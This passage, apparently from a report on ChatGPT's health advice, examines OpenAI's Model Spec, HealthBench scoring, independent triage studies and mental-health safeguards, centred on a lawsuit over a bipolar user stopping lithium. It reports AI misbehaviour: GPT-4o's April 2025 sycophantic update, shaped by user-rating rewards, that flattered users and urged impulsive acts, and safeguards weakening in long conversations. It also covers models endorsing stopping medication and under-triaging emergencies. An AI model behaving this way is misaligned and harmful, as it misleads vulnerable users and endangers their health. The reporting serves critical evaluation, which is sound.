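An answer that followed the February 2025 version would explain that stopping lithium suddenly raises the risk of relapse and that psychiatrists usually reduce the dose in stages. It would also suggest ringing the clinic now instead of waiting a month. Assuming the rule on regulated advice read much as it did in October, the answer would not give a timetable for coming off the drug or say that he no longer needed it. It might also leave out his sleep, because the self-harm rule did not yet cover mania, though a well-informed model could still have mentioned sleep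 as medical information.

Under the October 2025 version, ChatGPT would have to try to recognise the lack of sleep as a warning sign. It would tell him that he sounds full of energy but has slept very little, and that this may be a bad time for a big decision. It would encourage him to contact his psychiatrist and someone close to him soon. It would not tell him he was manic, because that would be a diagnosis. It would also not help him stop, even if he insisted, because nobody can override the rule on mania.

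The October 2026 answer would probably have much the same content but make more use of what ChatGPT already knew about him. Newsroom America describes a new subsection on how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. If the man had mentioned in the spring that his last episode began with sleepless nights, ChatGPT could remind him of it. It would set out what he might lose by stopping and leave the choice to him. It would still need to recommend a licensed professional explicitly if the old rule remains. Even without that rule, leaving out the psychiatrist would be hard to reconcile with care or harm minimisation.

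Read literally, the 2025 rule forbids the safest advice for this man, which is not to stop treatment before he has spoken to his psychiatrist, because that is definitive advice about his own treatment. OpenAI presumably wouldn't object to it, since the approved reply about dizziness also tells the user when to consult a doctor. But the rule's wording doesn't distinguish advice to change a treatment from advice to continue it for now, and the two carry very different risks.

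Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT supported him in stopping his medication, which would not fit any of these answers. A model could give such support while trying to follow the Spec if it could no longer see an important earlier message. OpenAI notes that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system cuts it down, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know which parts the model can still see. If the message about bipolar disorder had been cut, a later question about giving up "the tablets" could look routine. The reports on Rosenthal's suit do not indicate whether this happened to him.

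### The Spec and the usage policy

OpenAI revised the Spec two days before the October 2025 clause on tailored advice took effect. The clause restricted such advice, while the Spec gave an example of a good answer to a man asking what was wrong with him.

There is a good case that the Spec and the policy agree. OpenAI presents them as complements, and both leave the final advice to a licensed professional. Baker Donelson reads the policy as notice to users that ChatGPT's output may be wrong and doesn't replace professional advice, which is close to the disclaimer the Spec requires. That reading also fits the assurance, reported by The Decoder, that the policy revision left the model's behaviour unchanged.

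The documents complement each other especially well for developers. A hospital's software company can lift the rule on regulated advice and have the model recommend a dose, but the usage policy then requires the company to involve a licensed professional, who takes responsibility for the advice.

The usage policy and the Spec fit together much less well when someone asks about himself. The policy's test was whether advice was tailored, while the Spec's is whether it is definitive. An answer can easily be tailored without being definitive, as in the approved reply about dizziness, which offers one man a probable cause for his symptom. On the broad reading of the October 2025 policy, he might have broken OpenAI's rules by receiving an answer that OpenAI presents as correct. The 2026 guidance on memory would have widened the gap, since drawing on a user's history makes an answer more tailored.

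Bloomberg Law found that ChatGPT was still drafting contracts, which goes somewhat beyond equipping a user with information and also weakens the claim of consistency. A critic could add that OpenAI lists protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm" among the Spec's goals. On that view, OpenAI has ChatGPT answer helpfully to keep customers and add a disclaimer to protect the company if the answer turns out badly.

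The disclaimer is also useful because some people will call a doctor after reading it. The conflict over individual users mostly disappeared when OpenAI narrowed the policy in November 2026.

The October 2025 text still leaves a gap, because a developer needs only an explicit instruction to lift the rule on regulated advice. The model cannot reliably check whether a psychiatrist is involved, and OpenAI writes that it generally gives developers broad latitude. A medication app with no clinician behind it could therefore get definitive advice from a model that follows the Spec correctly, and OpenAI would have to catch the breach of its usage policy afterwards.

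## How ChatGPT's health answers are tested, by OpenAI and by others

The Model Spec describes the answers OpenAI wants from ChatGPT, and the company tests how closely its models match that description. Its published scores have risen a great deal since GPT-4o. Independent researchers have found much weaker results, especially when members of the public ask the questions. None of the main tests gives a separate result for advice on psychiatric drugs.

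### How HealthBench works

OpenAI released HealthBench, its main test of health answers, in May 2025. The company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on the test, which contains 5,000 conversations in 49 languages, TechRound reports. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, a model generated some of the conversations, and others came from testers trying to make models fail. The person asking may be a patient or a clinician. OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty, so a score of 60% does not mean ChatGPT gets 40% of everyday health questions wrong.

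Each HealthBench conversation ends with a message from the user. The model under test writes the next reply, and only that reply is graded, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Physicians have already written the grading criteria for that conversation. Each criterion awards up to ten points for something the reply should do, such as telling the user to call an ambulance, or deducts points for something it should not do, such as inventing a clinical detail. There are 48,562 criteria in all, or about ten per conversation.

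A second model does the grading, and OpenAI used GPT-4.1. The UK AI Security Institute has its own version of the test, and its documentation, Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, sets out the procedure. The grader takes one criterion at a time, reads the conversation and the reply, and decides whether the reply meets it. There is no partial credit. The score for a conversation is then:

*points for every criterion met, penalties included ÷ total positive points available*

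A perfect reply scores 1, and a harmful one can score below zero. The average over all the conversations has a floor of zero.

### A reply scored by hand

In the lithium example, a man who is sleeping three hours a night asks whether he can just stop his tablets. A model might reply, "If you feel this well, stopping makes sense. Do it gradually, because stopping suddenly can bring the illness back. Mention it to your psychiatrist next month."

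Suppose a second model writes a longer reply that opens with the same endorsement but also includes a warning about his sleep and advice to call his psychiatrist before he changes anything. The replies and criteria in this example are made up, but the scoring arithmetic is HealthBench's.

| Criterion | Weight | Short reply | Longer reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to contact his psychiatrist before any change | +9 | 0 | +9 |
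| Explains that stopping suddenly raises the risk of relapse | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Points out that so little sleep may be a warning sign | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| Uses language a layperson can follow | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Endorses his decision to stop | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Total, out of 25 | | 2 | 17 |
| Score | | 0.08 | 0.68 |

The short reply scores very low, as it should. The longer one scores 0.68, which would be a good result for any current model, even though it begins by telling a possibly manic man that stopping lithium makes sense. Raising the penalty to ten points would only lower its score to 0.60. A reply can earn back the points it loses for a dangerous sentence by being thorough elsewhere, even though the man may remember only the sentence that agreed with him.

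If ChatGPT failed in the way Rosenthal alleges, supporting his decision, but also gave accurate pharmacology, its answer could still have scored fairly well on HealthBench. The score would depend on whether the physicians' criteria penalised agreeing with him, and by how much.

### Scores since GPT-4o

OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-4o scored 32.0 out of 100 on HealthBench, while o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 59.8. On HealthBench Hard, a selection of 1,000 difficult conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.0. Some of its answers may still have had value, but penalties cancelled out whatever points they earned. Because the reported score can't fall below zero, the actual average may have been negative.

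The later scores below come from two OpenAI system cards, the company's reports on how it tested a model before release. OpenAI published *GPT-5.6* (2026) in August and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. It corrected the Astra figures later that month because it had misconfigured the original tests. All the scores are out of 100, before any adjustment for length.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
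|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | – |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | – |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 21.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) | 52.1 | 27.1 | 56.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 34.2 | 68.2 |

On the original test, o3's score from 2025 is still higher than Astra's. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the system card for the model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, reports a HealthBench Hard score of 46.2 for the version that reasons before answering, well above Astra's score a year later.

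Length is a more plausible explanation than a loss of medical knowledge, which is very unlikely. A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, and OpenAI acknowledges that developers could inflate their scores this way. It now adjusts scores for length, with 2,000 characters as the standard. On HealthBench, the adjustment subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above the standard and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Astra's answers averaged 1,760 characters, so the adjustment raises its score by 1.4 points to 58.3. On HealthBench Professional, its answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the adjustment lowers its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

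Scores also depend on who runs the test. Inspect Evals used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and got the same result for GPT-4o as OpenAI did. But in its run, o3 scored only 50.5 on a sample of 250 conversations, compared with about 60 in OpenAI's. The sample's standard error of about two points explains some of that gap, but probably not all of it. The gap of nine or ten points is larger than the difference between GPT-5.5 Instant and Astra on the same test.

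OpenAI thinks HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling" for the best models and recommends its successor, HealthBench Professional, instead. OpenAI launched the new test in April 2026 alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of ChatGPT for verified medical professionals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. *InclusionMed* (2026), a paper on another medical benchmark, reports that the test has 525 cases. They cover consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. As in HealthBench, a model writes the next reply and a grader checks it against physicians' criteria.

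Scores on HealthBench Professional have risen quickly. GPT-5.5 Instant, which served ordinary ChatGPT users until August 2026, scored 38.4 after the length adjustment, and Astra reached 64.7 in September. But the person asking in this test is a clinician, who can usually spot a bad answer and has the patient's notes, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how well ChatGPT answers patients asking on their own. OpenAI reports that gains on the test have predicted gains on its private tests, which is some reason to expect patients to benefit too.

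### Comparisons with doctors

Physicians who wrote HealthBench replies without AI scored 0.13, against 0.32 for GPT-4o. The gap may reflect longer replies rather than better advice, since about 39% of the criteria concern completeness and a doctor typing a reply probably writes less than a chatbot does. Physicians who could start from replies by OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.48, about the same as those models alone.

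OpenAI has since tried a fairer comparison, which it describes in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026). It asked physicians to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared those answers with the models', reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' on accuracy, communication and the other qualities it considered, and found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed context.

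This study is better evidence than a HealthBench score because doctors judged whole answers. But OpenAI ran it, and Dataconomy criticised it for not making the results available for external review. The comparison also involved an unfamiliar task for doctors, because writing an answer to a stranger doesn't use most of their skills.

OpenAI also monitors health conversations in ChatGPT itself. It reported in June that the share of health replies with a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not give the share before or after, so the fall could have been from 10% to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

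### Psychiatric drugs, long conversations and urgent care

HealthBench sorts its 5,000 conversations into seven themes, none of which is psychiatry or medication. The largest are global health, with 1,097 conversations, and responding under uncertainty, with 1,071. The conversations may well include questions about antidepressants or lithium, but OpenAI does not report a score for those questions. A model could get much worse at them without visibly changing its overall score.

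HealthBench is also weak at testing long conversations. Some of its conversations have several messages, but everything before the last reply is fixed. It therefore measures how a model responds to a difficult history, but not whether the model would have created that history by agreeing with the user a little more each week. OpenAI looks for such drift in separate tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which a simulated user talks to the model at length and reacts to its replies. OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies, so a conversation with one bad message among the model's fifty would still score 98%.

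HealthBench gives more attention to sending people to care, with 482 conversations on emergency referrals, nearly a tenth of the total. A version called HealthBench Consensus covers only 34 behaviours on which physicians strongly agree, and the OpenAI card for GPT-5 uses part of it to measure failures to warn users in potentially urgent situations. GPT-4o made more than 50 times as many of these errors as the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI published the figure to show progress, but it also shows the relative weakness of GPT-4o, the default model when Rosenthal began using ChatGPT.

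### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space inside ChatGPT for health conversations. Users could connect their medical records, Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal, Function and Peloton. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and meant to support medical care without replacing it. It suggested using the product to understand test results, prepare for appointments, plan diet and exercise, and compare insurance.

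OpenAI first opened a waitlist and gave a small group of users access to it, outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Users could connect medical records only in the United States. The company expected to open it to everyone within weeks, but the wider launch came on 23 July and covered only US users aged 18 or over. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), they can use it on the web and on iPhones, with a free or paid account. They can connect Apple Health, records from supported US hospitals, the clinic chain One Medical and the testing company Function Health.

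The main change in July was to let ChatGPT, with the user's permission, draw on connected records in any conversation, not just in the separate Health space. ChatGPT asks for permission each time by default, but a user can choose to always allow access. In January OpenAI had promised that information in Health would never flow into a user's other chats. It then found that its early users had more than 70% of their health conversations outside Health.

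This could be a real improvement for someone taking a psychiatric drug. If a man who came to ChatGPT for help with poems, as Rosenthal says he did, mentioned that he was sleeping badly, ChatGPT could find a prescription for a mood stabiliser in his records. But he would need to have connected those records, and they might be wrong, since OpenAI warns that a drug may stay on the list after a patient has stopped taking it. If he had stopped taking the mood stabiliser, ChatGPT could respond as if it still protected him.

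OpenAI's statement that Health is not for treatment is also getting harder to apply. The company suggests using ChatGPT to "consider the factors across options a doctor discussed". If a psychiatrist has offered a patient two drugs, doing this is very close to helping the patient choose one.

### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

The first independent safety study of ChatGPT Health appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February 2026, while access was still limited. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 60 patient scenarios across 21 specialties, from problems a patient could treat at home to emergencies. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers then ran every scenario under 16 conditions, changing details such as the patient's race, whether a relative played down the symptoms,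 and whether the patient had insurance. That gave 960 interactions, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Mount Sinai does not name the model ChatGPT Health was using at the time.

ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of the emergencies. It also sent 64.8% of the patients who could have stayed at home to unnecessary care. Both figures appear in *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on a different triage test. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reported that it told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and some with impending respiratory failure to get an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

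The tool did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but badly where the danger was less obvious. In one asthma case, it identified the early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. The researchers also found that its alerts for users at risk of suicide appeared inconsistently.

Each scenario counts 16 times toward the 51.6% figure, so a few emergencies that the tool consistently misjudged could account for much of it. The patients were also fictional, and the study tested the product at only one point in time, as the researchers point out. On the other hand, real patients might have described their symptoms less clearly than the researchers did. Mount Sinai's statement that about 40 million people were using the tool every day is almost certainly wrong, because OpenAI had given that figure for health questions in ChatGPT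 as a whole, and only a small group had access to ChatGPT Health.

OpenAI came closest to answering at a press briefing in July, when a reporter asked about the Winters lawsuit, which also seeks to halt ChatGPT Health. Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice-president of health products, replied that the latest GPT-5 models correctly recommend immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoid unnecessary escalation 99% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* quotes her remarks but gives no details of the test.

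The models had changed since the winter, and OpenAI's cases may have been easier. But going from roughly half right to 99% for both emergencies and non-emergencies would be remarkable, because a tool that sends more people to hospital usually catches more emergencies but also raises more false alarms. Without access to the cases, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement is real.

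### Psychiatric emergencies

Few of the standard triage cases are psychiatric. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 chatbots, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, on 112 psychiatric cases. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write the cases, which included patients with mania, psychosis and severe depression, and a psychiatrist on the team checked each one. The cases covered four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment. Each chatbot received one message per case, containing every relevant fact, and chose an urgency level.

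The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. In all 763 other mistakes, they recommended more urgent care than the case called for. Accuracy was lowest, at 19.6%, for patients who needed to be seen within a week, although clinicians also disagreed with one another more often about the intermediate cases.

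These results are much better than those for ChatGPT Health, and Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that the product, its users and the information it receives may all affect performance. Their own messages were unusually helpful to the models because they left nothing out. The median length was 564 words, more than most people in crisis would type. The researchers also used the models directly, without the safeguards and hidden instructions that come with a consumer product. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant, and a third is a contractor there. Microsoft also paid for the clinicians' ratings.

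In the missed emergencies, the chatbots often recognised that a patient was deteriorating badly but gave a less urgent recommendation because he was not suicidal or violent. A manic patient can easily deteriorate badly without being either. The chatbots also reported high confidence in all 23 wrong answers, so a user would have had no warning that they were wrong. According to the paper, people in a manic state may come to a chatbot to talk about their grand plans without mentioning their mental health.

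Weilnhammer and colleagues measured how urgently chatbots tell people to seek care. They did not test advice about drugs, so a chatbot could pass their test and still suggest a dangerous dose. Medication safety is among the subjects the Mount Sinai team plans to study next.

### What happened when people did the asking

Researchers or models wrote the questions in all of these tests, but in a University of Oxford trial, members of the public wrote them. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which had 1,298 participants in the UK and was also published in *Nature Medicine*. Each participant read a scenario written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and had to work out what might be wrong and what to do next. Some used a chatbot, while the control group used whatever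 they would normally use at home, mostly Google.

The study used GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*. When the researchers entered the full scenario themselves, the chatbots identified the right condition 94% of the time. Participants using the same chatbots identified it about 34% of the time and chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than the control group. These figures appear in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

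About half of the mistakes seemed to come from what users left out. One participant told a chatbot about severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and it suggested indigestion when the right answer was gallstones. Wording also mattered. Two participants had the same scenario, with a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One got advice from GPT-4o to rest in a dark room. The other, who had written that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever, got advice to go to an emergency department.

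The study does not show that chatbots made people worse off. The subheading of Oxford's press release calls them "less helpful than search engines", but the release goes on to describe a finding that they were no better. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI at Stanford, pointed out that people may ask about their own symptoms differently from how they ask about a made-up patient's.

OpenAI replied that it had phased out the model in the study and that its current models are significantly better at health questions. It gave the New York Times internal data showing that these models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. That is a fair answer to someone deciding whether to use ChatGPT today, but it is less useful against a complaint about 2025, when GPT-4o was still in use.

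### How a model can score well and still fail its users

Both results can be true because a benchmark that begins with a complete description measures only the chatbot's medical knowledge. The Oxford figures show this most directly. The chatbots could identify the condition 94% of the time, but most of that advantage disappeared when ordinary people had to supply the facts and interpret the replies.

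HealthBench is more realistic than that. It has 594 conversations in which the user has left something out, and a model can earn points by noticing and asking. But the test doesn't measure whether the user would have answered, truthfully or at all, or whether the model would have used the answer well. If OpenAI's newer models do ask six times as often, they should do better than GPT-4o with a user who forgets to say where the pain is, but they may not do much better with one who doesn't want to mention that he has stopped sleeping.

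Bean and colleagues found that chatbots often mixed good and bad recommendations, and that participants struggled to tell them apart. In HealthBench, a grader adds points for the good parts of a reply and subtracts points for the bad ones. A patient can't offset bad advice against good in this way, because he has to decide whether to follow a recommendation. The asthma reply in the Mount Sinai study could have earned points for explaining the warning signs, even though a patient who followed its advice would have stayed at home.

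Bean and colleagues want developers to test chatbots on real users before release, much as drug companies run clinical trials. To cover a case like the one Rosenthal describes, such a trial would have to last for months, enrol patients who already trusted the chatbot and wanted it to agree with them, and track what they then did with their medication. An ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers stand by while a patient stopped a mood stabiliser on a chatbot's advice, so much of this testing will probably have to use simulated patients.

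## ChatGPT's safeguards for users in a mental health crisis

OpenAI has added most of ChatGPT's protections for people in a mental health crisis since April 2025. The earlier ones dealt mainly with suicide and self-harm, and on 3 October 2025 the company extended them to mania and psychosis. Rosenthal says he went into hospital between June and December 2025, so which protections he had depends on the month he was admitted. Few of the protections cover advice about medication.

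### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The fault arose in training. OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some signals reward correct or safe answers. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

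A man who is glad to hear that he can stop his lithium may well give the response a thumbs-up, and that rating stays the same if he relapses two months later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published days after the update, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see the problem. That night it changed the hidden instructions ChatGPT receives, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch.

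Rosenthal began using ChatGPT in June, so he would not have used the April version. But the rollback only returned GPT-4o to its earlier version, and OpenAI gave no measure of how sycophantic that version was. In August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) acknowledged instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", and did not limit them to the week of the faulty update.

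### Break reminders and big decisions

On 4 August 2025 OpenAI introduced break reminders. During a long session, a pop-up tells the user that they have been chatting for a while and asks whether it is a good time for a break. One button reads "Keep chatting". OpenAI did not say how long a session must last before the reminder appears, and gave no evidence that people stop when they see one.

The reminder depends on session length, so it can appear during a harmless evening of coding and never appear to someone who asks ChatGPT about their drugs in ten short visits a day. OpenAI wrote that it did not measure success by time spent, but that it considered whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product was useful, though a user who had become dependent on ChatGPT would also return often and look like a success by that measure.

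In the same announcement, OpenAI made a promise closer to what Rosenthal complains of, saying that new behaviour for "high-stakes personal decisions" would arrive soon. If a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them weigh the decision without giving an answer. Stopping a mood stabiliser is at least as serious, but OpenAI did not mention medical decisions. It also did not give a launch date or publish a test of the new behaviour.

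### What OpenAI admitted in August 2025

Later that month, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described the protections ChatGPT already had. Since early 2023, the company had trained its models to refuse instructions for self-harm and to respond with supportive language. ChatGPT referred suicidal users to a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. Separate programs called classifiers checked replies and blocked those that went against the model's safety training. Human reviewers examined threats to other people and could report them to the police, but OpenAI did not report self-harm cases, to protect users' privacy.

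OpenAI also reported that GPT-5, the default model since earlier in August, gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The company did not publish the underlying rates.

OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through replies they should have blocked. It also said its protections had concentrated on acute self-harm. As an example of what they could miss, OpenAI described a user who has not slept for two nights and announces that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not recognize the danger, or might treat the statement as playful, and could "subtly reinforce" the belief by asking curious questions. Feeling invincible on no sleep is close to a textbook description of mania. OpenAI said it was working on an update to GPT-5 that would tell such a user that sleep deprivation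 is dangerous and that he should rest.

### Why long conversations weaken the safeguards

OpenAI's most important admission was that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly give a helpline number when somebody first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. Scott Winters's suit alleges a similar problem with medical advice, EMARKETER reports, saying that ChatGPT first told him to see a doctor and later dropped the warning.

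OpenAI did not explain the cause, but part of it is probably that a model writes each reply by continuing the text of the conversation, including its own earlier replies. Safety training makes a cautious answer to a worrying message more likely. But if the conversation already contains two hundred friendly replies that agree with the user, they make another such reply more likely, which weakens the effect of the training.

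OpenAI's test design fits this explanation. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes difficult test conversations that are usually very long and contain bad replies from older models. Those replies make the test harder only if a model tends to continue in the same way.

Models have probably also had less safety training on very long conversations, which are rarer and take more work to write and grade. When ChatGPT trims these conversations, it can also remove earlier warning signs.

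ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about a user for later conversations, can carry the problem from one conversation into the next. If it has stored that a man feels dulled by lithium and wants to live without it, a new conversation begins with his side of the argument, perhaps without the warning ChatGPT gave him. OpenAI reported in May 2025 that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy generally. Without memory, however, ChatGPT has no record in a new chat on Tuesday that the user mentioned suicide on Monday.

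Rosenthal says that his exchanges with ChatGPT grew more intense and that he came to depend on them. If so, this was the kind of use in which OpenAI had found its safeguards least reliable.

### Routing to reasoning models

In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. ChatGPT already had a router, a program that picks a model for each message. The router would switch to a model such as GPT-5-thinking when it detected signs of "acute distress", whichever model the user had chosen.

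OpenAI said it chose these models because it trains them to reason about its safety rules before replying, and because its tests showed they followed the rules more consistently and were harder to manipulate. It gave no results specific to people in distress. Routing began between the 2 September announcement and 27 October, when OpenAI listed it among the changes it had already made.

The router helped protect paying users who still preferred GPT-4o, because it could move a dangerous conversation away from that more agreeable model. But it has to detect distress first, and a man who cheerfully writes that he has never felt better and is throwing away his tablets may not appear distressed.

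### The October 2025 update

OpenAI announced its largest change in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October. The new model had already been live since 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. It used the guides to train the model and to measure the results. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for example by writing ideal answers. In one published example, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT tells him plainly that no outside force can do that, takes him through a calming exercise and suggests that he talk to a professional or a friend.

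For the clinical evaluation, psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether each of more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations was desirable. They compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated the change in real conversations and ran automated tests, comparing the new model with the 15 August version of GPT-5 in both cases.

| Area | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' grading (against GPT-4o) | Estimated fall in real use (against August GPT-5) | Automated test, August to October |
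|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% (677 replies) | 65% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 replies) | 65% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 replies) | about 80% | 50% to 97% |

All three kinds of evidence support the conclusion that the October model was very probably better than its predecessors, but it is hard to tell how much better.

On the automated test for psychosis and mania, the share of failing replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of nearly 90%. The clinicians found a drop of only 39%. One would expect theirs to be larger, because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI says was worse than the August GPT-5. The two sets of conversations may have differed. The model may also have learned to satisfy OpenAI's guides better than it satisfied psychiatrists, since OpenAI used the guides for both training and marking. The clinicians'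 figure deserves more trust, though they also worked for OpenAI's project.

Clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" agreement. Labelling replies good or bad by coin toss would produce 50% agreement, so the clinicians agreed much more often than they would by chance, but they still often disagreed about what a good answer looks like. OpenAI did not publish the share of undesired replies for either model in the clinical comparison.

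OpenAI built the automated tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Choosing cases this way makes the old model look worse than it would on a neutral sample, and probably makes the improvement look larger. The estimates from real use count bad replies only in conversations that OpenAI's system has flagged, so they omit replies to any crisis the system misses. City AM's *ChatGPT* dismissed the whole upgrade as "an illusion of care", which goes too far given the clinicians' results, but nobody outside the company could check OpenAI's numbers.

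OpenAI also claimed "over 95% reliability" in longer conversations. It reported this figure under suicide and self-harm, and the accompanying chart covers requests for instructions. The figure therefore offers little reassurance about a long conversation in which ChatGPT gradually comes to agree with a patient's view of his medication.

### How many people show signs of psychosis or mania

In the same announcement OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The calculation is:

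*800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week*

The Decoder reached the same figure. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one group, so the numbers can't be added together. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share showing signs of psychosis or mania in a week had stayed the same, it would have been about 630,000 people.

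These are not diagnoses, and because the condition is rare, even a small error rate can change the estimate a lot. If the detector wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 5,000, those errors would account for 160,000 of the 560,000. It will also miss people who are ill but write nothing unusual. Some of the people counted would have been manic or psychotic anyway, so the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anybody ill. Still, a small change in how ChatGPT responds to these users affects a great many people.

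### A small step back in November

OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.1 addendum, published on 12 November 2025, that the next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October model on its difficult tests for mental health and emotional reliance, though still better than the August model. Early measurements from real use suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep investigating.

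If Rosenthal's conversations ran into November or December, he may have used GPT-5.1. OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. Some had become attached to the model (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Developers could still build products on it.

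OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and because newer models now offered the warmth and conversational style people had missed. It did not present the retirement as a safety measure. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, 0.1% probably still meant hundreds of thousands of people. These people had made an effort to keep using a model known for pleasing its users, so a disproportionate number of them may have depended on it.

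In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses" and wrote of "treating adults like adults". Many users wanted this, but a patient who has decided to stop his medication may well find it preachy when ChatGPT tells him again to call his psychiatrist.

### Additions in 2026

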